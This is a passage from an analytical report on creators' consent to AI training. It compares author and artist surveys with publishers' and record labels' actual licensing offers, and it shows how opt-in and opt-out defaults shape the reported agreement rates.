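Opposition was lower in a 2026 survey by Muse Group, a music software company, which asked musicians about AI features they might use. Only 41% rejected training on other people's work without permission. A guitarist who wants a tool to clean up a recording may not be thinking about who made the training data. The musicians answered as customers and about other people's songs, so the figure doesn't show that they care less than novelists about their own work.

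Creators lose nothing by being asked for permission, so a poet who would love to be in a training set and a poet who would never allow it can both answer yes. A result of 98% is therefore good evidence about who creators think should decide, but it doesn't show what they would decide. Only 3% of respondents in the ALCS and Authors Guild surveys, and about 6% of the academic authors discussed below, think permission is unnecessary.

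ALCS also asked who should handle any licence. Only 4% preferred to deal with their publisher, against 81% for ALCS and 15% who weren't sure. The 81% is probably too high, because ALCS was asking its own members about itself. But even after a large correction, few writers would want their publisher to decide, and publishers made the decision for most of the licences in the record of deals.

### Would you say yes?

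*Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) is the survey that most directly asked whether authors would allow AI training on their work. The Macquarie University researchers reached members of the Australian Society of Authors with the society's help in November and December 2024, and offered three A$200 prizes to encourage replies. They received 419 responses but give no response rate. Of those who responded, 79% would not allow training on their existing works whatever the pay, and 77% said the same of future works.

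Academic authors were more willing. In late 2024, MIT Press asked about 6,000 of its authors whether, and on what conditions, they would support licensing their books for training. More than 850 (about 14%) replied in their own words. Brand, Carrera and colleagues sorted the replies and classed 50% as open to licensing or actively supporting it on conditions such as payment and reliable attribution. About 10% were undecided, 3% would accept wholly unregulated use, and another 3% would accept use without consent or pay if the author got credit. Opponents, some of whom wrote things like "HELL NO", presumably make up the remaining group of roughly a third.

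Brand, who runs MIT Press, and her colleagues conclude that "a clear majority" supported well-designed partnerships with developers. That majority was 56% at most, and it includes people who were merely resigned. One author in the "open" group disagreed with the practice but thought it inevitable and wanted to be paid.

The gap between 21% in Australia and 50% at MIT Press probably has several causes. Academics usually live on a salary and want their ideas to spread, while many of the Australians were trying to earn a living from books. In the ALCS survey, 68% of academics were concerned about training on their work, compared with 82% of journalists and scriptwriters. The form of the question probably mattered too, because an MIT Press author could write "yes, if you credit me", whereas the Australians' main choice was between refusing at any price and agreeing with or without money.

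The best evidence that wording matters comes from surveys that put different questions to the same people. ALCS asked members whether they would want to be part of a scheme if ALCS could secure compensation for AI training where individual licences weren't practical, and 81% said they would. Four questions later, it asked whether they would back a licence that let developers train AI on their works, and 48% said yes, 17% said no and 35% weren't sure. Every respondent had to answer both questions, so at least 4,511 writers, a third of the total, wanted compensation but didn't say they supported the licence that would fund it.

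A writer can reasonably say yes to the first question and no to the second, because the first can be read as "this is going to happen anyway, so do you want to be paid?" and the second as "should this happen?" But ALCS put the 81% in its summary, as evidence of a readiness to license, and left the 48% in the tables at the back. The lower figure is the better measure of whether writers consent to training. The 81% was also conditional, since 72% of the writers expected to be able to opt out of any scheme.

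Draft2Digital, which distributes self-published books to online shops, varied the product instead. In August 2024 it surveyed a community of more than 300,000 authors and small presses, though Draft2Digital's *2024 AI Training Survey Results* (2024) doesn't state how many answered. The survey described a car company that wanted to train a model on a 75,000-word novel, along with thousands of others, for office software for its staff. Of those who answered, 49.5% said no amount of money would be enough. That share rose to 62.8% when the product was an app that writes short stories for the car company's customers in the style of their favourite authors.

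Some of the refusals were also less firm than they first appeared. Before the two examples, Draft2Digital asked whether it mattered how a developer used the model, and 76% said they would withhold their books from a competing product. But 37% then named a minimum price for the story-writing app. Only 24% had not objected to competing products, so at least 13% of all respondents, or about one in six of those who had refused, first said they would withhold their books and then named a price.

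Conditions matter as much to traditionally published authors. In the Authors Guild's survey, 38% would license their work if they could control its use in the model's outputs and got extra pay for any substantial, identifiable use. A third would still refuse, and 29% didn't know. If the developer couldn't block prompts such as requests to imitate the author, 78% would refuse. Earlier in 2023, 65% supported a collective system for paying authors, according to the Authors Guild's *Survey Reveals 90 Percent of Writers Believe Authors Should Be Compensated*. As in the ALCS survey, a larger share of authors supported a scheme for paying writers in general than would license their own books.

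The table sets the two kinds of question side by side. A dash means that the organisers published no comparable figure.

| Survey | Developers should ask, or use opt-in | Would agree to training or a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Society of Authors | 98% | – |
| Authors Guild, late 2023 | 96% (consent and pay) | 38%, with control over outputs |
| DACS | 95% | 84% would join a scheme that pays |
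| ALCS | 91% | 81% would join a scheme that pays; 48% support a training licence |
| University of Cambridge | 86% | 48% favour collective licensing |
| Association of Photographers | 85% | 10% at most |
| MIT Press | – | 50% on conditions, 6% on few or none |
| Draft2Digital | – | 50% for office software, 37% for a competing product |
| Liang and colleagues | – | 21% for existing works |

Figures range from 85% to 98% in the first column and from about 10% to 84% in the second. The highest figures in the second column come from questions that mention payment and assume the work will be used. The photographers' low figure comes from a question about their interest in licensing images as machine-learning data, which sounds like an invitation to help.

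Many creators haven't made up their minds. About a third chose "not sure" or "don't know" when the Authors Guild and ALCS offered that answer. Copyright Licensing New Zealand's *Writers & Publishers AI survey results* (2025) found a similar share among 120 writers and publishers, of whom 30% favoured a training licence or a levy on AI output, 34% opposed it and 36% were unsure. The organisation sensibly calls its data largely inconclusive. An opt-out scheme would count all these undecided people as willing and an opt-in scheme as unwilling, so the default could determine how a third of authors are counted.

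### What an offer of A$1,000 would win

The Macquarie figures allow a rough estimate of how many authors would accept a particular offer, such as A$1,000 to each of the 419 respondents for letting a developer train on one existing work.

1. If 79% would refuse at any price, 21% would allow the use. That is about 88 people.
2. Of those 88, 76% want money, which is about 67 people. The other 21 don't.
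3. Half of the 67, about 33 people, named a minimum below A$1,000.
4. Adding the 21 who don't want money gives about 54 people, or 13% of the respondents.

The same sum in percentages is 21% × 76% × 50% = 8%, plus 21% × 24% = 5%.

This estimate assumes that everyone who didn't refuse would agree, and that the people who don't want money would let the developer use their work anyway. If those people all want something else the offer lacks, such as credit, the total falls to 8%. The estimate also leaves out anyone whose minimum was exactly A$1,000, because Liang and colleagues count them in the half who wouldn't take less. Respondents typed their own figures, and A$1,000 is a natural number to type. Another 35% of those who wanted money named between A$1,000 and A$10,000, and if all of them had typed exactly A$1,000, 19% would accept the offer. So the survey supports a range of 8% to 19%, with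 13% as a reasonable middle.

It is harder to know whether people meant what they wrote. Some of those who named a price may have been opening a negotiation and would take less. More importantly, the estimate assumes that every refusal is final. If just one in ten of those who refused accepted a real contract, the total would rise from 13% to 21%. Draft2Digital's survey suggests that some refusals are not final, although many of its respondents who named a price wanted $5,000 or more. The estimate therefore depends more on how firm the refusals are than on the exact price.

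By the same arithmetic, only about 20% of these authors would accept even an offer of A$100,000, because so few respondents objected to the price.

### What a yes depends on

Interviews can explain why someone would refuse A$100,000, though a few dozen are too few to produce useful percentages. Gero and colleagues spoke for about an hour each with their 33 North American writers, who ranged from full-time romance novelists to people who post fan fiction for free. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. They recruited these 20 participants, whose average age was under 29, through their own contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr.

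The writers cared so much about who the buyer was that Gero and colleagues added a question about it after the first interviews. Many would ask less of a non-profit than of a large technology company, though the professionals generally wanted payment from both. Draft2Digital read several hundred explanations from authors who would refuse at any price, and 25% said that AI companies are unethical or untrustworthy, which tied for the most common reason. An author who refuses for that reason might agree to license the same book to a university.

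Creators also want to know what the model is for. A poet told Gero and colleagues that knowing the end result would make opting in much more attractive, and several writers would happily contribute to a model that taught people to read. A fantasy novelist would consider agreeing if nobody could use the model to compete with the novelist's own books, but thought this impossible to enforce because users would lie about writing a novel. A company can promise not to launch a story-writing app much more easily than it can promise that a general-purpose chatbot will never help anyone write a fantasy novel.

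Attribution is especially important to academics. Many MIT Press authors thought publishers should insist on it in any deal, and that a developer who couldn't provide it shouldn't get the books. Ordinary training makes attribution very difficult because each book's influence is spread across the model's parameters. RAG can cite its sources, so many academics might accept it more readily than training. Publishers also tend to have a stronger contractual claim to license books for RAG than for training, so a publisher that wanted to please its authors could start by licensing RAG.

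But a rule that credited everyone would upset some people. A few of the workers Kyi and colleagues interviewed thought that they weren't famous enough for credit to matter, or that the credit belonged to their employer. Others didn't want their names attached to things they couldn't control. One designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work.

Many writers see payment as a sign of respect for their labour, so a small payment can be worse than none. One journalist worked out that a fair share might be 23 cents and didn't want a cheque for that amount. Some writers in the ALCS survey worried that taking money would look like approval, and one insisted that it could only be compensation for theft, not a licence after the fact. A creator who accepts payment for past training hasn't necessarily agreed to future training.

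Individual creators also distinguish between their own works, which a single licence for a whole catalogue can't reflect. The designer who worried about the far right didn't much care what happened to the designs he made for his employer, but would be angry if a company made money from his personal projects. One writer had published essays throughout a gender transition and was happy for people to read the old ones online, where their dates and context were visible, but feared what a model might do with them without that context.

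Some creators are keen to have their work used for training. A novelist who had never used a language model said that influencing how the machine thinks was "probably" a surer way to secure a place in history than an encyclopedia entry. Some writers from racial groups that models represent poorly wanted to contribute so that the models would include people like them. A publisher that refused every deal on its authors' behalf would misrepresent these writers' wishes, just as Taylor & Francis's deals misrepresented the wishes of the authors who complained.

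The employees in the study by Kyi and colleagues mostly accepted the rights holder's authority. Those who thought consent was unnecessary reasoned that their company had paid for the work and owned it, which is close to the argument about the staff reporter. But one programmer said that workers couldn't really tell the company not to use their code. A signed employment contract wouldn't show which of these attitudes a worker held.

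Gero and colleagues also asked who would best look after writers' interests. Most of the writers would trust only other writers, and some relied on their agents. They didn't name publishers, governments, universities or technology companies.

### Why an early yes may not last

Nearly everyone Kyi and colleagues interviewed thought generative AI wasn't yet good enough to replace them, and some had agreed to training, or said they would, for that reason. A software engineer was comfortable with models learning from his code because the tools were weak, but said he would be much more reluctant once they could threaten his job prospects. A novelist who didn't mind training on work she had sold was worried about the day a model could write a convincing novel.

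That study appeared in January 2025, before the finding later that year that readers preferred a trained model's writing to that of human experts. The condition that made some of these people comfortable may therefore no longer hold, and a survey from 2024 is weak evidence of what they would say in late 2026. A contract signed in 2024 is similarly weak evidence of a creator's current wishes, though it still binds them.

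Established novelists told Gero and colleagues that they worried more about new authors than about themselves, because someone selling a first book has little power to strike out a clause and may regret accepting it if the book becomes famous.

Kyi and colleagues recommend that companies ask creators for consent again as the technology and people's working conditions change, although a later refusal wouldn't require anyone to remove work from models already trained. But they acknowledge that people ignore notices, and the tenth email about machine learning will get less attention than the first. It would be simpler for the creator's permission to expire with the developer's licence, often after a few years. The intermediary has to negotiate a renewal then anyway, and could ask its contributors about the specific buyer and price at the same time.

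An author's early refusal may not last either. One poet and translator would hold some pieces back until they had earned what they could, and wouldn't worry much about them after that. If many authors thought this way, they should be more willing to license old works than new ones, but Liang and colleagues found almost no difference. The respondents who objected seem to have objected to something other than lost sales.

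### What these surveys can't establish

None of these surveys used a random sample of creators. People chose whether to answer, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to do so. In the MIT Press survey, about 425 authors were open to licensing on conditions, which is half of those who replied but only 7% of those the press contacted. The true share of contacted authors open to licensing could be anywhere from 7%, if everyone who didn't reply would have refused, to 93%, if they would all have agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't rule out 30% or 70%.

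A larger sample isn't necessarily more representative. The ALCS survey had 16 times as many respondents as the MIT Press survey. Its figures would be extremely precise if its respondents resembled all writers, but nobody has checked whether they do. The British government's consultation on copyright and AI attracted more than 11,500 participants. Ocula reports that 88% of those who used the online form wanted to require developers to get a licence in all cases, and only 3% backed the government's preferred option, an exception with an opt-out. Campaigners on all sides encourage their supporters to answer consultations, so these figures mainly reflect who chose to respond.

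Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. In a survey reported by Publishers Weekly (2025), almost all writers who didn't use AI were concerned about training on copyrighted text, compared with 61% of advanced users. In the Macquarie survey, 82% of respondents had never used generative AI in their professional work. A sample with more users might have produced fewer refusals, although it isn't clear whether using AI makes writers less concerned about training or less concerned writers are more likely to use it.

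The organisations that run these surveys usually want something from the result. ALCS hopes to sell licences, the Authors Guild is suing OpenAI, and the Association of Photographers is lobbying for new laws. They choose the questions and the headlines, and they are sometimes careless. This doesn't mean they invent answers, and ALCS deserves credit for publishing the 48% that doesn't suit it. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) says that members' income is "down by 142%", which is impossible because income can't fall by more than 100%. PetaPixel's account of the same survey says income rose by 10%. It also gives an average loss to AI of £34,900 and a total that it converts to $1.4 million, or about £1 million. Dividing the total by the average suggests that the average comes from just 29 people.

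The best turnout in this area was for a ballot by Equity, the British performers' union. In December 2025 it asked 7,746 film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure protections against AI. According to Screen Daily, 75% voted and 99% of them said yes. That is about 74% of everyone eligible, so a majority would have said yes even if every absentee had voted no. But members were voting on a bargaining tactic. Equity demands that producers get informed consent before using performers' data for training, and an actor who voted yes might well give that consent for a decent fee.

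These surveys mostly reached people who belong to a professional body or have published a book. None sampled Reddit users who answer questions, or stock photographers like Marta as a group, although both supply a lot of licensed training data. Members of a professional association may have different views, or stronger ones, than people who upload holiday pictures for a few dollars.

A stock library or publisher could run a much better survey at little cost, because it has a list of its contributors. It could pick 500 at random, ask whether they would accept a deal, naming the developer, the product and the fee, and follow up with those who don't reply. It would then know roughly how many contributors say they would accept, before it signed on behalf of all of them.

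## What creators did when intermediaries gave them a choice

Since 2024, several book publishers have offered their authors licences for AI training. Cambridge University Press and HarperCollins both report that most authors agreed. These responses are revealed preferences, meaning choices that people actually made from the options they had, and they seem to contradict the surveys. But a novelist loses nothing by telling a survey that she would refuse AI training at any price, whereas refusing a publisher's offer means giving up the fee, and accepting it binds her for years.

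The publishers also followed different procedures, which makes for a natural experiment, a situation in which circumstances rather than a researcher place similar people under different rules. This one is very rough because the sums, the kinds of author, and the authors' knowledge of the deal also differed.

| Publisher | If the author doesn't answer | Author's payment | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
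| Cambridge University Press | Book stays out | 20% of net revenue | A majority agreed |
| University of Michigan Press | Book stays out | "Where relevant" | No public figure |
| Johns Hopkins University Press | Book goes in | Under $100 a title per licence | No public figure |
| HarperCollins | Book stays out | $2,500 a title | "Vast majority" agreed |
| Black Inc | Book stays out | 50% of net receipts | Many agreed, many refused |

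### Cambridge waits for a yes

Cambridge University Press was writing to its authors by May 2024. *Cambridge University Press now asking authors* (Leiter, 2024), posted that month, reproduces an email that a law professor received from the press. Authors who agree sign an addendum to their existing contract. Ben Denne, who runs the academic books programme, told the Authors Alliance that authors have to reply that they are happy with the use, and that the press doesn't treat silence as agreement.

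The managing director, Mandy Hill, called this a "huge extra investment" in The Bookseller's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment writes to 20k authors* and expected it to slow the press's deals. The press still signed a "significant revenue-generating deal" covering a subset of its publishing after consulting more than 40,000 authors, according to *Generative AI*, part of the press's 2025 annual report.

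The number of authors who agreed is harder to establish. In October 2024 Hill said that only a small minority were declining. By January 2025 the press had contacted about 17,000 authors, and the Authors Alliance reported that the majority had opted in. The annual report has a heading about a majority choosing to opt in, but it gives no percentage and doesn't specify whether this means a majority of everyone contacted or of those who replied.

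Read literally, the Authors Alliance's sentence refers to a majority of everyone contacted, or at least 8,501 of Cambridge's 17,000 authors. If it refers only to a majority of those who replied, the number could be far smaller. When MIT Press surveyed its authors, about 14% replied. Like Cambridge, it was writing to its own authors, and it wanted the answers to inform its licensing plans, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) explains. At that rate, about 2,380 of Cambridge's authors would have replied, and a majority could be as few as 1,191, or 7% of those contacted. The literal reading is more natural, and a contract addendum probably gets more replies than a survey, but Cambridge could settle the matter by publishing the size of the majority.

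Hill's remark about a small minority declining is weaker evidence than it sounds. Under opt-in, an author can withhold her work by ignoring the email, so a publisher will rarely receive many written refusals.

Cambridge's request was also partly an attempt to persuade authors. Hill said the press wanted "to be able to tell them why this is a good thing". That was not improper, but authors who heard the case for licensing from a publisher they trust were in a different position from those answering a survey run by a campaigning writers' group.

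The authors who signed early didn't know who would use their books. In March 2025 Denne said that the press was still talking to possible licensees, but he could describe the terms it had in mind. Attribution was a "red line", and a developer would generally have two to five years to train, after which it would destroy the dataset but keep the models. An author who signed on that basis knew that the use was AI training and roughly what would happen when the licence ended, but she had to trust the press to choose the buyer and the price. She still consented because, unlike Marta, she knowingly let someone else make those decisions.

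#### Co-authors and contributors

When a book has several contracted authors, all of them must agree. Denne said that "quite a sizable number" of books were stuck because some of their authors had opted in and others hadn't. If 80% of authors agree and co-authors decide independently, a two-author book will have full agreement 64% of the time, and a three-author book about 51%. The number of stuck books also suggests that many authors refused or never answered, since few books would be stuck if nearly everyone had said yes.

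For a collection of chapters by different people, Cambridge asks only the editors, and takes an editor's consent to cover the contributors. Denne's reasons were that contributors don't typically get royalties and that it would be logistically impossible to contact them all. The lack of royalties is an odd reason to leave them out, because it means they get neither a say nor any money. Two historians who write a monograph together must both sign, but some of the consents Cambridge has received came from one editor on behalf of a dozen contributors, who may never hear about the licence.

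#### What a Cambridge author might earn

Cambridge offers authors a 20% royalty on net revenue from AI licences. The Authors Alliance asked Denne about a hypothetical $5 million deal, and he said that for training, the press would divide the money among the titles in the deal and then pay each author the royalty. If the deal covered 10,000 titles, each would bring in $500 and its author would receive $100, which two co-authors would presumably share. For a tool that looks books up while answering, the press would divide the money by use where the licensee can count it, so a standard work on Roman law could earn much more than an obscure one.

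To match the $2,500 HarperCollins offered, Cambridge would need $12,500 per title, or $125 million for the same deal. It seems unlikely that many academics signed for $100. Hill said many of them saw AI as a way to spread their work.

### Johns Hopkins takes silence as a yes

In July 2025 Johns Hopkins University Press told its authors that it would license their books for AI training unless they opted out by the end of August, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation. The press has about 3,000 older titles and expected to pay authors less than $100 per title for each licence. It resembles Cambridge in the type of author and the likely payment, and differs mainly in how it treats authors who don't respond.

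Barbara Kline Pope, the press's executive director, told authors she worried that developers already had the books from pirate sites, and thought a contract with rules on how the books could be used was the best protection available. The terms would stop the developer from generating competing content. She also feared that "the window may be closing" for such deals. The press did not name the developer.

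Agreeing required no action, but an author who wanted to refuse had to sign an addendum with a clause acknowledging that the work "may suffer" because the press would not exercise AI rights in it. An assistant professor who hopes to publish a second book there could easily take the clause as a warning, though perhaps the press's lawyers only wanted to prevent an author from complaining later that nobody could find the book.

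The university's president, Ron Daniels, also got the email, because the press published his book on universities and democracy in 2021. His representative wouldn't say what he would do. If he did nothing, his book was included by default, as were the books of authors who missed the email in August.

A public database of AI data deals lists this offer under *Johns Hopkins University Press*. The entry has a field for whether creators are compensated, marked "Yes", but no field for whether they agreed. The opt-out, the most important fact about this deal, appears only in the notes, so anyone who counted deals by the database's fields would miss it.

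The University of Michigan Press leaves out books by authors it can't reach, such as those who have moved, retired or died without leaving an address, whereas Johns Hopkins includes them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out practices it adopted in April 2025, the Michigan press says it expects to license for training only the books of "contactable authors who have opted-in". This rule will exclude some authors who would gladly have agreed, but under it no book is licensed without its author having had the chance to refuse.

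### What silence shows

Economists have measured how much defaults change people's choices, mostly for decisions with larger stakes than $100. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that had required employees to sign up for its retirement savings plan, then began enrolling new employees unless they objected. Participation was 86% among employees hired after the change, compared with 49% among those hired before it who had worked there about as long. So for more than a third of employees, whether they saved for retirement through the plan depended on the default.

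Some people keep a default because they never read the letter, or because they mean to deal with it later. Others take the default as advice, which would be reasonable at Johns Hopkins, where the director argued for the deal in an email.

We can't tell from the 86% or the 49% how many employees wanted to save. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll et al., 2009) describes a company that came closer to finding out by requiring each new employee to hand in a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to enroll. After three months, about 69% had enrolled, compared with 41% when the company later left employees to sign up on their own. A publisher could copy this by asking authors about AI licensing on the web page where they check their royalties, with yes and no boxes that both start unticked. It would still have to decide what to do about authors who never log in, but far fewer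 authors would leave the question unanswered.

Automatic enrolment in pensions is popular partly because most people want to save for retirement but don't get round to it, so the default helps them do what they intended. The comparison with licensing is limited, because the surveys give no reason to assume that most authors who stay silent intend to license their books. If an author doesn't answer Johns Hopkins, we can conclude at most that she either missed the email or didn't object strongly enough to sign the addendum by 31 August.

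When an author doesn't answer Cambridge, their wishes are just as unclear, but the book is left out. Cambridge loses a book it might have licensed, and the author forgoes about $100. Denne said the press was arranging for authors to opt in later, so a mistaken exclusion is easy to correct, whereas a model already trained on a wrongly included book stays trained on it.

### HarperCollins offers $2,500

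HarperCollins made the clearest offer, since it covered one deal with a stated price, unlike the permission that Cambridge sought. In November 2024 HarperCollins asked thousands of authors to let their older nonfiction titles be used for AI training, according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*. A developer would pay $5,000 per title for three years of training, split evenly between the author and the publisher. The developer promised to limit its model's output to 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text, and not to scrape books from pirate sites.

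An email quoted in The Bookseller's *HarperCollins signs contract with tech company* said that HarperCollins had to keep the buyer's name confidential, though press reports soon identified the buyer as Microsoft. The email was otherwise unusually frank for a sales pitch, mentioning the fear that AI models "may one day" make everyone obsolete.

The comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith received this email from his agent about *Santa's Husband*, which is a picture book, although the deal was for nonfiction. He posted the email online with the comment "Abominable" and declined. Fortune (2024) reports that he also said he would "probably do it for a billion dollars". A survey researcher would have to decide whether to record his answer as a refusal at any price or as a willingness to accept a very high one.

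In Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024), Robert Gottlieb, the chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, said that "the majority" of his authors were uneasy about the terms, largely because they didn't know who the buyer was. He also doubted that the three-year term meant much, because nobody can untrain a model afterward. But Publishers Lunch reported that HarperCollins' chief executive, Brian Murray, said in an interview that "the vast majority of authors that we have spoken with" had opted in. Open Road Integrated Media's *Truly Global* (2025) dates the interview to 13 January 2025.

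Both men could be right. Gottlieb was speaking about his own clients in the first days of the offer, and someone can be uneasy about a contract and still sign it. Murray referred only to authors "spoken with", which could exclude many who never answered the request or whose agents declined without a conversation. Like Cambridge, HarperCollins hasn't given a percentage.

Each yes that HarperCollins received is fairly strong evidence of the author's wishes, because the publisher asked about this particular use, stated the fee and the limits, and took nothing away from anyone who refused. The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI* infers from Kibblesmith's posts that there was no room to negotiate, but a fixed price doesn't invalidate consent, any more than it does when people buy bread. The evidence is weaker because the buyer was secret, and the writers whom Gero and colleagues interviewed cared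 a great deal about who would have their work.

### Black Inc gives its authors a few days

Black Inc, an independent publisher in Melbourne, asked its authors in March 2025 for permission to sublicense their books for AI. The offer was also opt-in and split net receipts equally. But the clause, quoted in ArtsHub's *Industry shocked after Black Inc Books asks writers to consent*, covered use "in connection with the development of any software program", and the publisher didn't say which AI company it had in mind. The authors had about a week to respond, according to the dates in Holloway's *Publishers Face Backlash Over AI Rights in Author Contracts*.

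The Australian Society of Authors welcomed the opt-in but objected to nearly all the other terms. It said authors couldn't judge the payment without knowing the deal, had no time to get legal advice, and would be granting permission for all future licences at once. The society wanted authors to approve each licence separately, or at least have a right to be told about it. It also thought some might fear that refusing would damage their relationship with their publisher. It put the average Australian author's income from creative work at A$18,200 a year, which means many authors can't easily risk upsetting a publisher.

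A spokesperson for Black Inc said that many writers had already agreed, while ArtsHub's *AI copyright crisis* reports that many refused. Both can be true, but they don't show what percentage of writers agreed. The novelist Laura Jean McKay said writers were being asked to "sign our own death warrant", according to ArtsHub's *Australian writers join global AI backlash over scraped writing*. An AI researcher who had published four books with Black Inc signed. He sympathised with its position as a small publisher but wished it had been more open and less hurried.

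His case shows why an author's agreement needs interpreting. He knew far more about AI training than almost any other author, but he still couldn't have said who would train on his books or for how much. A less expert author who signed within a week to stay on good terms with her publisher may not have been expressing any view about AI. Cambridge also asked for permission before it had a deal, but it told its authors what principles it would apply and gave them time to decide.

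### What musicians can refuse

Record labels have also promised their artists a choice. In October 2025, Universal Music settled its copyright suit against Udio, whose software generates songs from written prompts, and the two announced a licensed service. Warner Music reached a similar agreement with Udio's rival Suno that November. Both labels presented participation as opt-in.

Warner promised artists and songwriters "full control over whether and how" their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions appear in new AI-generated music. The list omits sound recordings, which the label usually owns or controls, and the promise concerns the music the model generates. A singer can therefore stop Suno's customers from generating a song in her voice, but she may not be able to keep her albums out of the training data.

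Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, similarly told staff that the company wouldn't license a model that used an artist's voice, or built new songs out of existing ones, without the artist's consent. Udio reportedly planned to pay participating artists for training as well as for outputs, which suggests that the choice at Universal may also cover training. In both cases the choice comes from the label's policy, and if that policy changes, an artist whose contract gives the label full control of the recordings may have no right to a choice.

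Many musicians on a recording aren't the "artist". A session drummer who took a flat fee in 1994 presumably won't get a consent form, and neither will the backing singers, although the model is trained on their performances too. They are in much the same position as a contributor to an edited volume.

The announcements came before the licensed services existed, and neither included the number of artists who had opted in. If a label publishes that number, readers will need to check whether it counts artists who agreed to training or artists who let customers imitate their voices, because a singer might well allow training on her recordings but not imitation of her voice.

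### Creators who acted when nobody asked

Some intermediaries gave creators no choice about AI, so the creators could respond only by changing how they used the platform. The best study of this is about Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures that anyone may use for free. In 2020 Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 images that companies could use to train commercial AI systems. Christian Peukert and colleagues compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with similar photographers whose pictures weren't, before and after the release. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, published by Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, summarises the results.

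The two groups behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards, the photographers in the dataset uploaded around 40% fewer new images than the comparison group, and more of them stopped contributing altogether. The reaction was stronger among professionals and among people with more pictures in the dataset. The gap widened after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion made image generators widely available. Photographers in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, the site's paid section, whose rules prohibit AI training.

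This is good evidence that the release caused the change. If photographers had been getting bored with Unsplash or discouraged by the arrival of image generators, both groups should have declined together. However, Unsplash didn't choose the pictures at random. The dataset consisted of nature photographs, and nature photographers may differ from others in ways that only showed up later. The two groups' similar behaviour before the release makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

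The photographers' motives are less certain, because nobody asked them. Many also post on Instagram, and their activity there didn't change, so they hadn't simply moved their work to another site. Those who joined Unsplash+ seem to have done so to avoid AI training, but it also pays contributors, so a professional might have joined for the money. All of these photographers had already agreed to let strangers use their pictures for free, even commercially. Some evidently regarded AI training as different, so their broad permission was a poor guide to what they would accept.

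The share of photographers who objected may differ from the 40% fall in uploads. For example, if one professional uploads 40 of the 100 pictures that ten photographers upload each month, her departure alone would cut uploads by 40%. Professionals did react more strongly, so the share who objected could be well below 40%. It could also be higher, because some amateurs may have objected but kept uploading.

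Users of the programming site Stack Overflow protested more visibly. *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (2025) reports that after the site announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, some users worried that their contributions were training AI models without proper consent, and deleted or altered their old posts. Moderators restored posts and suspended some of the people responsible. The site's position was that contributors had released their answers under an open licence and that other programmers relied on them, which is a fair point about an answer that thousands of people use.

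The protest shows that some users objected strongly enough to destroy work they had been proud of. It doesn't show what proportion of users objected, because those who were happy with the partnership had no reason to delete anything. Once the site started restoring deleted posts, the number of missing posts no longer reflected how many people wanted theirs removed. Someone who sees the answers still on Stack Overflow today could easily mistake their presence for users' acceptance of the partnership.

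### How authors can refuse in one study and agree in another

HarperCollins' offer included more than 150 Australian authors, according to the Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024). It went out in November 2024, the month the Macquarie researchers began surveying Australian authors. In that survey, 79% said they would not allow training on their existing work whatever the pay. HarperCollins' $2,500 was worth about A$3,800 at the time. By the method used earlier for an offer of A$1,000, the survey answers imply that between 13% and 19% of respondents would have accepted that amount, whereas Murray reported that a "vast majority" accepted HarperCollins' offer.

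Differences in who gets counted could explain much of this gap, even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 100 authors have one book each, and in a survey 79 say they would refuse training and 21 say they would allow it. Their publisher then sends an opt-in request. Of the 21 willing authors, 20 say yes, because their books are left out unless they reply. Most of the unwilling authors ignore the email for the same reason, but 10 write back to refuse, so two-thirds of the replies are yes. If the publisher had used an opt-out instead and 25 of the 79 had objected, the other 54 would have had their books included despite being unwilling.

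| What someone counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers to the survey | 79% refuse |
| Replies to the opt-in request | 67% agree |
| Books licensed under opt-in | 20% |
| Books licensed under opt-out | 75% |

All four figures describe the same people with the same opinions. A publisher could truthfully announce that two-thirds of the authors who responded had agreed, while a writers' group could say, just as truthfully, that four-fifths were opposed. The last two rows matter most for a developer's claim about consent. Under opt-in, every licensed book belongs to an author who agreed, whereas under opt-out, 54 of the 75 licensed books belong to authors who would have said no if asked.

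This can't be the whole explanation if Cambridge's majority was a majority of all 17,000 authors it contacted. Academics are more willing than other authors to allow training, as the MIT Press replies showed, and Cambridge promised to insist on the attribution that many of them wanted. HarperCollins asked only about older nonfiction, while many members of an authors' society write novels or children's books. An offer for one old book, with limits on what the model can reproduce, is also easier to accept than "training AI on your work" in general, which may make respondents think of the most alarming product they have read about.

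Pressure explains some of the rest, since an author who would refuse a researcher may hesitate to refuse the editor reading her next manuscript. It probably matters more at Black Inc than at Cambridge, where Denne said the press wasn't giving authors "a hard sell".

The most important difference may be the alternative people have in mind. A survey respondent who refuses can imagine a world in which developers leave books alone. An author who receives HarperCollins' letter knows that the developer will train its model whatever she decides, and that her book may already be in a pirated collection. One title among thousands makes no noticeable difference to the model, so she is choosing between $2,500 and nothing. She could support a law against AI training and still sign the addendum without contradicting herself.

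An author's signature on a licence is evidence of what she thought of the offer, and her survey answers are better evidence of what she thinks of AI training. This holds even though economists tend, with good reason, to trust what people do over what they say. A developer that holds her signature can say that she agreed to this licence, but not that she approves of AI training or would have chosen a market in which other companies were already using her books without asking.

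HarperCollins' licences should begin to expire around the end of 2027. If the developer wants to train new models on the same books and the publisher asks again, authors will know much more about what these models can do and what happened to their sales. Publishing the renewal rate and the number of authors asked would provide better evidence than anything the publishers have released so far.

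## Opt-out registries and machine-readable refusals

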